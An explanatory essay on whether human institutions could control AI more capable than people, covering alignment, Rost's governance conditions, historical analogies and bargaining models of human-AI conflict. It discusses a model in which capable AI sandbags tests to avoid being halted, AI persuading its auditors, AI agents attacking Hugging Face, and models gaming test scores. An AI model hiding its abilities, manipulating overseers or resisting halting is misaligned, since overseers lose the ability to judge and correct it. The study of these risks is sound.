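# Could human political institutions keep control of AI systems more capable than people?

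## What stable human control would mean

Companies are building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that already outperform people at some kinds of mental work, and several of these companies want systems that outperform people at most kinds. If they succeed, whether people can still decide what happens, and for how long, will depend partly on what engineers can build into the systems and partly on politics. People have long used elections, courts, budgets and treaties to keep some control over armies, states and large firms, which are stronger than any one person. Nobody knows whether institutions like these could keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

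The debate concerns two levels of AI ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people and their organisations at nearly all mental work.

### Control, alignment and stability

Human control means that people can, through their institutions, direct, correct and stop AI systems, and that this ability lasts. A company that can switch a system off but cannot change how it behaves has only part of this control. So does a parliament that passes an AI law that no agency can enforce.

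Alignment is the degree to which an AI system's goals agree with what people want, whether or not people can force it to comply. In a New York Times article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly calls machines beneficial "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our objectives".

An AI system can be controlled or aligned without being both. Suppose a hospital sets an AI system to shorten patients' stays, and the system starts sending frail people home too early. It hides nothing and stops when the managers order it to. The managers control a badly aligned system, and the harm lasts only until they notice it and act. Now suppose a system runs a country's power grid, tax office and police, pursues what the citizens want, and has secured itself so well that no vote or engineer could alter it. That system is aligned, and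 the citizens have no control over it. They may live well, but they have no remedy if the system has misjudged them or if their grandchildren want something else.

A well-aligned system might also help people keep control. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about the true objective, and he expects them to be more controllable and more deferential. You On AI's *Stuart Russell*, a short guide to his ideas, lists the design's principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what those are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, because a person who tries to switch it off is giving it evidence about what people want. But this control depends on the machine's own disposition, so if the training went wrong, people with no other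 way to control the system would find out too late.

The last basic term is political stability. An arrangement is stable if no party able to overturn it would gain by doing so, and if it recovers from shocks. The parties include AI systems and the companies, armies and governments that might use AI to escape limits that others accept. An arrangement can be safe from a party either because the party is unable to overturn it or because the party would not gain by doing so. Prisons rely on inability, since most prisoners would gain by leaving but can't. Many democracies rely on incentives, since the army could take the capital within a day but its officers don't try because they expect nothing good to come of it. A large capability asymmetry, meaning a difference in ability between AI systems and the people who oversee them, first weakens security based on inability. Security based on incentives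 can survive if the stronger party still does better inside the arrangement than outside it. A stable arrangement is not necessarily just, since a dictatorship that ruled through obedient AI might be very stable.

### How the long term changes the problem

An arrangement that looks safe from one year to the next can still be likely to fail within a century. Suppose that each year carries a 1 percent chance that people lose control for good. The chance that they still have it after *T* years is 0.99^*T*, which is about 90 percent after ten years, 50 percent after 69 years, and 37 percent after a hundred. The 1 percent is only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real figure, and it may be far higher or lower. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping control for a century, people would have to hold the yearly risk to about 0.1 percent.

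This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same every year. If it began at 1 percent and halved every ten years, the chance of never losing control would be about 82 percent. Lasting control is therefore possible even if the risk starts above zero, but the risk must keep falling. It would rise if AI systems improved each year while the people and agencies overseeing them did not, which could easily happen.

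The calculation also treats a loss of control as final. Suppose instead that people who had lost control had a 10 percent chance each year of regaining it. With the same 1 percent annual risk of losing it, they would hold control in about 91 percent of years over the long run. Democracies have recovered from coups and occupations, so the definition of stability should include recovery from shocks. An AI system only slightly more capable than its overseers might make mistakes that let them regain control, but a far more capable one probably would not.

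### Two starting intuitions

The fear that people would lose control of thinking machines is older than the field of AI. In his 1951 lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing questioned the common belief that a machine cannot think for you. If thinking machines came, he wrote, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". As the essay *Mocking AI Panic* points out, Turing considered the prospect "remote", though "not astronomically remote", and thought that if such machines came at all, they would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

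Russell makes the same point with what he calls the "gorilla problem", which Shortform, a publisher of book summaries, explains. The ancestors of gorillas and humans diverged about ten million years ago. Humans became much more intelligent, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans choose to do. Humans mostly bear gorillas no ill will, but they want the farmland, timber and minerals found where gorillas live. If people build machines that surpass them as they surpass gorillas, people might fare no better. According to The Next Web's report on Russell's book, humans would probably not keep their supremacy and autonomy "given the current attention being given to the AI control problem", which leaves room for the outcome to change if people work harder on the problem.

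Many specialists think worry about superintelligent AI is misplaced, and Russell argues against them in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. A natural reply to the comparison with gorillas is that gorillas did not build humans, choose what humans would want, test early versions or decide which to keep. People do all of this with AI systems, and Russell holds that machines have no objectives except the ones people give them. People also have practice in directing things more able than themselves. Shareholders steer aircraft makers although none of them could design an airliner alone, and governments steer central banks although no minister could run the banks' models. Russell defines an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, which covers corporations as well as robots.

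The reply has weak points. A corporation consists of people, who work at human speed, can quit or testify against their employer, and mostly share the values of the society that regulates them. A firm made of AI systems might have none of these checks. Giving a machine an objective is also harder than it sounds. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), leading AI models have tended to put a high test score ahead of what their designers wanted, most visibly when AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Russell argues that greater intelligence makes this worse, because a more intelligent machine is more likely to achieve its objective, even a badly chosen one.

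The gorilla comparison is also weak evidence if taken as a forecast. It shows that greater ability can give one species control over another's future, even without malice. But it is a single case, and gorillas had no laws, no way to switch humans off and no part in making them. The dispute is over whether such things would make a difference, and the comparison cannot settle it.

### Three levels of relative capability

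Much of the disagreement arises because people have different systems in mind. "More capable than people" could describe a system slightly better than a good government department or one far beyond any human organisation. The fair comparison is with people working in firms, agencies and states with their ordinary tools, since no single person would oversee AI alone.

As long as AI is weaker than people overall, it may beat every human at chess or at finding flaws in software and still need people to notice its mistakes and keep it running. A system that escaped human control could do grave damage, but people would very probably regain control.

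At near parity, AI systems are roughly equal to human organisations or slightly stronger. With time and help, people can still follow most of what the systems do, and neither side could be confident of winning an open conflict. Bargains and mutual dependence are most useful here, although bargaining theory suggests a risk of conflict when one side's lead is growing.

Far stronger AI is superintelligence, as defined above. People could no longer judge its plans on their merits, and they would lose an open conflict with it. Any control they kept would depend on what they had put in place beforehand, such as the system's goals or other AI systems able to restrain it.

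AI ability is very uneven across tasks, so placing a system at one of these levels takes judgement. The abilities that matter most for control are those that let one party escape or override another, such as long-range planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Proving theorems better than any mathematician gives a system little political power, but being able to run AI research without people would matter more, because the system could use that ability to widen its own lead.

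### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

By that standard, AI in late November 2026 is still weaker than people overall, though some of its abilities match or exceed the best human level. On 20 November Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* reports that two organisations reviewed the proof's computer code and said a day later that they were confident it was correct. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) makes clear that Alpöge guided the search himself, and the result is some 17 million lines of code with no paper to explain them. AI performs at a lower level in ordinary research work, but the gains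 are large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. AI still falls short of a professional standard on whole jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave real tasks from the research group Epoch AI to six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked as the two strongest models on 17 November. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

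The pace of AI progress is harder to establish than the level of AI capability, and it determines how long people would have while AI systems are close to human ability. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most striking evidence for a fast pace. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

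Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Mother Jones reports, though, that even most people who fear such outcomes expect the extreme risks to be a few years off.

OpenAI's figures give less support to that reading. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal ability index since August 2025. Epoch AI's index, which uses a different mix of tests, shows the industry gaining 14 points a year since late 2024.

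Tests may also overstate what AI systems can do, since a test needs answers that a computer can check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models had still improved, from clearly below the bar a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

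In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam estimates the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. For real work inside AI companies, his estimate is about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, sixteen at OpenAI. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times higher. Naam grants that steady doubling would soon close even a hundredfold gap, which takes only about seven doublings, but he argues that real-world ability is growing much more slowly than the benchmarks imply. Seven doublings take two years and four months at the pace on METR's original chart, one every four months, and seven years at one a year. Closing that gap would not by itself bring AI level with human institutions. Still, unless progress stalls, the period of near parity is likely to be short compared with a century, and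 an arrangement meant to last a century would have to hold against far stronger AI or stop anyone from building it.

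## How weaker overseers hold a more capable agent to account

People often depend on others who know more than they do. Patients trust surgeons, and parliaments give orders to generals whose plans few members could have written. Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal delegates a task, and the agent carries it out. The agent usually knows more about the work and may not want quite what the principal wants.

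### What the principal needs to understand

When a town council delegates the job of keeping a bridge safe to an engineering firm, it has to know enough about bridges to put the right things in the contract. A firm paid only to look for cracks may ignore rust. To monitor the work, the council must know the signs of trouble and which of the firm's reports to trust. A well-maintained bridge can still fail and a badly maintained one can stand for years, so to judge the firm, the council needs some idea of what a competent firm would have done in the same conditions. If the firm did badly, the council can impose a sanction such as withholding payment, provided it knows what the firm cares about and the firm can't avoid the penalty. As a last resort, the council can replace the firm if another firm is able to do the work and the council can tell that it is better.

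This can work even if no councillor is an engineer. The council can pay a second firm to inspect the bridge, compare costs with other towns, or go to court and have experts argue before a judge. But somebody on the council's side has to understand the work. If AI were only about as capable as people, its overseers could still get such help from human specialists. If it were far more capable, human specialists could not provide that help, so overseers would have to rely on other AI systems and establish that those systems were loyal too.

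*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) identifies three abilities people need to delegate to AI. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do, instruction is conveying what it should do, and control is keeping or regaining command of the situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. Treating control as a separate ability makes sense because a guard can cut the power to a machine he doesn't understand. But to know when to cut it, he needs either comprehension or a very obvious sign of trouble.

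### Rost's six conditions

Theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern think in roughly the same way. Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls this assumption cognitive comparability and asks what happens without it. He imagines a superintelligent AI system with a limited public office, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. A constitution confines it to that task, and human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the failures he finds would arise even if engineers had largely succeeded in aligning it.

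He judges this arrangement by six conditions, each of which he treats as necessary.

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding for far stronger AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons behind the use of power | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | The institution discloses what it does, answers for it and faces penalties | Depends on technical progress, but its parts fail together |
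| Corrigibility | People can correct, suspend or shut down the institution | Depends on technical progress, though this is open to dispute |
| Non-domination | Citizens can contest decisions, so nobody has unchecked power to interfere with them | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Decisions stay at the lowest level able to handle them | Structural failure that better design might repair |
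| Resilience | The rest of government keeps working if the institution fails | Structural failure that better design might repair |

Rost calls a failure structural when it comes from the gap in ability itself, and so appears however engineers build the system. Resilience fails because one system doing so much is a single point of failure. Rost suggests that several systems checking one another might help. Subsidiarity fails because a system that does well keeps getting more work. Legislatures may hand it further tasks, each time by a proper vote. It may exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards because it succeeded. The boundaries of its mandate may also blur, since most public problems are connected to others. Rost's remedies are constitutional limits that are hard to amend, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body to decide where the boundaries lie.

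Limits of this kind are often weak even between human institutions. If enough national parliaments in the European Union think a proposed law belongs at national level, the European Commission must review it. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve of them objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but it cited a lack of support among member governments, and it could lawfully have gone ahead. An independent body policing an AI system would also have to be able to tell whether the system had exceeded its limits. So Rost may be too hopeful in calling subsidiarity a design problem, though he concedes that enforcing the limits leads back to the problem of correcting the system.

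The failures of legitimacy and non-domination seem to him impossible to fix through design. Non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave whose owner is kind. Governments normally reduce domination by changing rules or dismissing officials, but neither helps if the power comes from superior ability. Of the two failures, domination is the greater threat to human control. Citizens might keep a working off switch over a system whose reasons they could not follow, so they would still have some control even though the system's authority was doubtful. They would have lost control of a system they could not contest at all.

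Rost takes his six conditions from democratic theory, so one can object that a system defined as smarter than everyone was bound to fail them. He answers that existing institutions vary in how well they meet the conditions. Central banks do well on accountability, for example, while the European Commission does less well on non-domination. This variation answers the charge that nothing could pass, but it doesn't show that every condition is necessary for keeping control. Rost also admits that existing institutions don't fully meet all six.

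### Why the checks fail together

Central banks show how accountability works when the agent knows more than the principal, but not vastly more. Politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy for short-term gain even though this causes inflation later, so many countries leave monetary policy to an independent bank. The bank publishes minutes of its meetings, its leaders testify before the legislature, and elected politicians have a say in who leads it next. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still question the governor, and if the answers are poor, they can press for someone else. Legislators can judge the bank's performance because the inflation rate is public and their staff economists can tell them whether the governor's explanation makes sense.

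If a far more capable AI system took the bank's place, the staff economists could not follow its reasoning even if it published every step. Its testimony would be no easier to assess. Legislators could threaten a penalty, but they would not know whether the system deserved one, and it might find a way around the penalty. With the bank, openness, testimony and penalties compensated for one another's weaknesses. But all three depend on legislators being able to judge the bank's work independently, so all three fail when legislators lose that ability.

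Multiple checks can be much less effective when they fail for the same reason. For illustration, if three checks each miss a serious fault one time in five, for unrelated reasons, a fault gets past all three less than 1 percent of the time. If they all miss for the same reason, it gets past them 20 percent of the time. Adding more committees would not help in the second case unless the new ones had another way to detect the fault.

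Rost adds that dismissing a central banker has no counterpart when the agent isn't a person, but this seems too pessimistic. In some ways a company can replace an AI model more easily than a government can replace a central bank governor, because it can restore an older version the same day. It is harder to know that the current version should be replaced and to have a substitute that does not share its faults.

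His other main case concerns the power to correct or dismiss. In an emergency, the Roman Republic could give one man, the dictator, nearly full authority, for at most six months and only to preserve the existing constitution. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. The story was written down centuries later and may be partly legend, but other early dictators did step down. Rost attributes these resignations to the dictator's limited advantage over everyone else, his place in a community that expected him to return to ordinary life, and the damage he would suffer if he refused.

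The Roman dictatorship lost its limits when commanders with loyal armies took it over. Sulla became dictator in 82 BC without a fixed term, and Julius Caesar made himself dictator for life in 44 BC. The limits had held when the rest of Rome could punish the man in office. A far stronger AI might still accept correction willingly, and Rost leaves open the possibility that it would reason its way to doing so. Overseers would then depend on its goodwill, since they could no longer enforce the rules.

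### Hidden reasoning and reasoning beyond people

How overseers can hold an AI system to account depends on why they cannot follow its reasoning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The company that made it treated its method as a trade secret. The court let judges use the program to inform a sentence but not to determine it, and required that they receive warnings about its limits. Researchers later found that COMPAS did no better than untrained volunteers who had very little information. Its reasoning was hidden rather than beyond human understanding, so disclosure would have solved the problem.

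Rost calls this opacity and distinguishes it from incomprehensibility, where people could see the whole reasoning process and still not follow it. Today's AI systems are at least opaque, because researchers can see the numbers inside a model but can explain only part of what those numbers do. Better tools may change that. If opacity were the only difficulty, Rost says, the failure of legitimacy would become a technical problem that might be solvable. But he expects superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because a system that outperforms people by taking mental steps they cannot take would lose its advantage if it were limited to steps they can follow.

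This last argument goes too far, because some conclusions are hard to reach but easy to explain, and others can be checked even if they can't be explained. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used computers to settle an open problem about whole numbers. Their proof filled about 200 terabytes, far more than anyone could read, but a computer could check every step. People can therefore use results they could not have produced and cannot follow. This method works because a theorem has an exact statement. Political oversight mostly concerns questions that no program can check, such as whether a tax reform is fair.

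### Unarmed rulers and armed servants

Civilian control of armies is a real example of a weaker party directing a stronger one. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010 and found that roughly half succeeded. Civilian control is therefore not automatic, but it can be very durable. Neither the American nor the British army attempted a coup during that period.

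Several things help keep such armies from seizing power. An officer who plans a coup needs many others to join, and if they hesitate he goes to prison. The soldiers he would order into the streets have parents and friends there. A new military government would need tax officials, banks and dock workers to cooperate. Officers also learn throughout their careers that their duty is to the constitution, whoever holds office. And civilians understand armies fairly well. A minister may be unable to plan a campaign, but she can read a budget, question a general and recognise that tanks outside parliament mean a coup.

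These restraints failed in medieval Egypt. Muslim rulers had for centuries bought boys, often from the Turkic peoples of the steppe, and raised them as elite soldiers known as Mamluks. Far from their families, they were supposed to be loyal only to the master who had bought, trained and promoted them. The sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a large Mamluk force. He died in 1249 while a crusader army was invading, and his Mamluks helped defeat it early the next year. His son Turanshah then arrived to take the throne and began giving his own followers the best positions. In May 1250 the Mamluks killed him. They and their successors ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

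The Mamluks had been loyal to the sultan personally, and their loyalty ended when he died. When his heir threatened their position, they had much to gain by removing him and no comparable force in Egypt to fear. An officer in a stable democracy serves an office that continues after its holder leaves, and he usually has more to lose than to gain from seizing it. Democracies have kept control of their armies for long periods by maintaining those incentives, while the sultans relied heavily on how they had raised their soldiers.

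AI systems resemble the Mamluks more than a modern army in their origins. Their makers choose them, train them to obey and give them no family or civilian life to return to. If a company trained its systems to be loyal to its current leaders, nobody could be sure what the systems would do once those leaders were replaced. Copies of one model might also find it easier to act together than officers do, because each copy could predict what the others would do. But developers have some advantages over the sultans. They can test the same system thousands of times before trusting it, and an AI system need not have the fear or ambition that drove the Mamluks to kill Turanshah.

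Neither case settles whether weaker overseers could control a superintelligence. Soldiers are stronger than the civilians who command them, but the civilians can follow their thinking. We can therefore learn from armies that a weaker party can stay in charge when the incentives are right, but not how it would do so if it could no longer understand what its agent was doing.

### Checking results and limiting access

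Perhaps overseers don't need that understanding. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and reject the view that it is a separate, superintelligent species. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without needing a great technical breakthrough to do so. They expect controlling AI to become a larger part of human work as AI takes over other tasks.

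Most of the methods that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend are familiar from other complex systems. Auditors and monitors examine what a system does. Fail-safes return it to a harmless state when something breaks, and circuit breakers stop it automatically when a quantity passes a set limit, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its task requires. Formal verification proves mathematically that software stays within stated limits. None of these methods requires anyone to follow the system's reasoning.

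Under this approach, the council from the earlier example would not need to understand how its engineers think, as long as it could test the bridge and keep the engineers away from everything else. The approach looks strong when the agent and its overseers are nearly equal in ability and people can test the results of the work. It gets weaker when results take decades to appear or when nobody agrees on how to measure them. Rost points out that a far more capable agent can anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it, and may be the only party able to tell whether those measures still reflect what people value. Limiting access can also stop an agent from doing its job, since a system that runs a power grid has to be able to switch parts of it off.

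*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that control without alignment is enough and that AI will spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety-critical fields adopt AI decades after it becomes technically possible, which gives overseers time to learn. The blogger oliviahelens objects in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that gradual effects wouldn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress resilience, meaning policies that help society adapt to harms it can't predict. Such policies help less if a far stronger system stops people from recovering.

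The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, thinks control would fail. In *Control Inversion*, he says that meaningful control requires people to comprehend a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could do essentially none of this reliably with superintelligence. Trying to control it would, he says, put them in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and he expects them to lose that conflict regardless of the limits in place at the start. The newsletter Import AI quotes his prediction that AI will "absorb power" as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, rather than give power to its users as a tool does.

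Aguirre's earlier essay *Keep the Future Human* describes superintelligent systems that could run hundreds of times faster than people, take in vastly more data, and combine into groups larger and more effective than any human organisation. Even at a hundred times human speed, a system would do twenty weeks of human work during an overseer's eight-hour day. Oversight also gets harder as the number of decisions grows. If AI systems made a million decisions a day and a thousand reviewers each examined fifty, 95 percent would go unexamined. Complexity may be the hardest problem, because the people who set a boundary must anticipate every way through it to stop a system that needs only one.

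Speed is the weakest of these points, because people can set limits in advance and have machines enforce them. Stock exchanges already do this for trades that happen too fast for any human to supervise. Sampling decisions helps with scale if bad ones are common enough to turn up, but it can miss a single disastrous one. Complexity is harder to answer, because limits set in advance work only if the people who set them foresaw the danger, and with far stronger AI they might not. Aguirre also assumes that the system works against its overseers. Alignment could make that assumption false, but then alignment would be keeping people safe, rather than Narayanan and Kapoor's methods.

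The two sides disagree mainly about which systems people will have to control, and less about methods. If AI is only slightly more capable than human organisations, people could keep much of their control by restricting its access and testing its results. Aguirre's doubts seem better founded for superintelligence, although his case rests on reasoning about systems that nobody has built.

### Overseers open to persuasion

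Even an overseer who can check results may have to listen to the system explain itself. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, to measure how persuasive AI already is. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. They released their first results in June and later added a follow-up survey from September.

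In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, held a text conversation, and then rated it again. A computer randomly assigned them to an AI model or a human persuader, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

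AI moved people's views about 13 points further than the control conversation did. The debaters moved them 8.3 points further, professional fundraisers 6.9 and ordinary people 4.7. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's. The debaters then received a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance, and AI remained about 4 points ahead. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7.

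AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The models wrote nearly 300 words per message and answered within a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

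These effects had mostly faded five to ten months later. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect on opinions or any effect on donations. This is only partly reassuring for oversight, because an official might approve a system while persuaded and be unable to reverse the approval after she changes her mind.

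Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned systems might persuade the people who audit them, but their experiments tested online volunteers talking with strangers about public policy, not auditors. A professional auditor would have records to consult, colleagues to ask and a reason to be suspicious. Knowledge gave some protection in the experiments, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The results also suggest some simple precautions, such as limiting how much and how fast an AI system may write to its overseers, and letting other people check its claims before the overseers decide. Nobody yet knows whether this would work against a system that writes more persuasively at the same length.

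### Why a capable system might hide its ability

Persuasion affects how overseers judge what they see, while concealment affects what they see. Governments and companies might adopt a rule of halting any AI system found to be highly capable. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show how such a rule can be self-defeating.

In the model, AI systems differ in whether they are highly capable and whether they are aligned. People test for capability but can't observe alignment. They would halt a system they knew to be highly capable, because on average letting such systems run would do more harm than good. A less capable system passes the test honestly. A highly capable one can either show its ability and be halted, or perform badly on purpose, at some loss to itself, for a chance to keep running. Hiding its ability is worthwhile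 if that loss is smaller than the value of continuing to run multiplied by the chance of escaping detection.

Under these conditions, every highly capable system hides its abilities, including the aligned ones. An aligned system may have even more reason to hide them, because it cares about people and would help them if it kept running. A low score therefore does not distinguish ordinary systems from highly capable ones, and catching a system hiding its abilities does not show that it is misaligned.

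In an example with invented numbers, each ordinary system is worth 1 to people, each highly capable one is worth −3 on average, and one system in five is highly capable. If all systems showed their ability, people would halt the capable ones and gain 0.8 per system tested. If the capable ones hid their ability and evaluators caught a quarter of them, the gain would fall to 0.35. People would still let low scorers run, because that is better than gaining nothing, so hiding would keep working. This holds only while fewer than about 31 percent of systems are highly capable. Above that, people would do better to halt low scorers too, and the model no longer settles into a predictable pattern.

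Mohseni's model leaves out some things that could help overseers. He defines alignment as caring about human welfare, so his aligned systems have no separate commitment to honesty. A system trained to tell the truth about itself, even if that meant being halted, would not behave as he predicts. The model also assumes that systems value continuing to run and can recognize when they are being tested. Mohseni cites experiments in which researchers got language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests. These show that concealment is possible, but they don't show that models will do it unprompted.

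Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone. His condition for hiding also suggests that overseers could put effort into detecting concealment, or make it less advantageous to the system. They could also respond to high capability by limiting access more tightly instead of halting the system completely, so that an honest system would lose less.

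## Why a small and growing lead could end in conflict

In Mohseni's model of concealment, overseers could halt any capable AI system they caught, and the system could not resist. A system nearly as powerful as its overseers might be able to resist. People and AI systems would then be roughly like two states in a dispute, each able to fight or offer terms. Political scientists have long asked why such states sometimes go to war even though war is expensive. Their work suggests that a fast-growing lead is more likely to cause war than a merely large one.

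### Why some deal is better than war

*Rationalist explanations for war*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), starts from the fact that war harms both sides. Suppose two states dispute a territory, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and the war would destroy a fifth of its value. Each state can expect 40 percent of the original value from fighting (0.5 × 0.8), so both would do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than that.

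If one side wins with probability *p* and war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, that side expects *p*(1 − *d*) from war and its opponent expects (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Together they expect 1 − *d*, so peace leaves them an extra *d* to share. This is true even when the odds are lopsided. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a state with a 90 percent chance of winning expects 0.72 of it from war and its opponent expects 0.08. Both would do better with a division of 85 to 15.

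A side's disagreement payoff is what it ends up with if there is no agreement. Here that is the expected result of a war, but in other disputes it might be the result of a strike or a shutdown. Neither side will accept less than its disagreement payoff, so a side that can do well without a deal, or make its opponent do badly, can demand better terms.

Fearon then asked what could keep rational leaders from reaching a deal that both prefer to war, and concluded that there are essentially two possibilities. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that it has reason to misrepresent. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both sides see a good deal but cannot bind themselves to keep it. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats disputes over things that nobody can divide, such as a throne, as commitment problems rather than as a separate cause.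 The rivals could avoid a war by tossing a coin for the throne if they could trust the loser to respect the result.

Private information does the most harm when it concerns strength. *Causes of War* (2024), by Baliga and Sjöström, surveys the mathematical models. If both sides know the odds of victory and don't know only how much the other dreads fighting, a mediator can propose a split in proportion to strength, and both will accept it. If each side's strength is partly secret, a weak side can pretend to be strong, and there may be no method of negotiation that guarantees peace. Suppose, for example, that each side's hidden strength could move the odds by up to 40 percentage points, and that war would do each side damage worth a tenth of what they are fighting over. By Baliga and Sjöström's formula, the chance of war is then at least 25 percent. If the damage to each side were twice as great,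 a peaceful settlement would be possible. The paper also rejects the common idea that evenly matched rivals are the most dangerous, since two sides that agree they are equal can split the prize in half.

Better information doesn't always prevent war. Powell points out that British leaders understood Hitler's aims better in 1939 than a year earlier, and were more willing to fight him as a result. Civil wars often continue for years after each side has learned what the other can do. He explains such cases by commitment problems, particularly those that arise from shifts in power.

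### A worked example

Suppose one side is stronger now but expects to be weaker soon. Its opponent can promise to share generously in future, but once the opponent is stronger, it will have an incentive to demand more. The declining side foresees this and may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately.

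Imagine that humans and an AI system compete for a resource that yields 1 unit of value a year. Both sides value each year's yield at 0.9 times the previous year's, so the resource is worth 10 units in total. Humans would win a war with probability 0.5 this year, but only 0.1 next year and every year after. If they fight, each side loses 1 unit of value and the winner keeps the resource for good.

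Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to each side. Next year, the AI could expect 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from a war, so it would accept no less than 8 of the 10, leaving humans at most 2. Even if the AI let humans have all of this year's yield, peace would be worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to them today. Humans therefore fight, although an enforceable equal split would give each side 5.

The AI cannot solve this by paying more now. All it has to offer this year is one year's yield, and the rest of the value lies in the future, where its promises mean little. But a smaller shift in power makes peace possible again:

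| Humans' chance of winning next year | The most peace could be worth to them | Value of fighting now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5 | 4 | Peace is possible |
| 0.3 | 4.6 | 4 | Peace is possible |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 4 | Humans fight |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4 | Humans fight |

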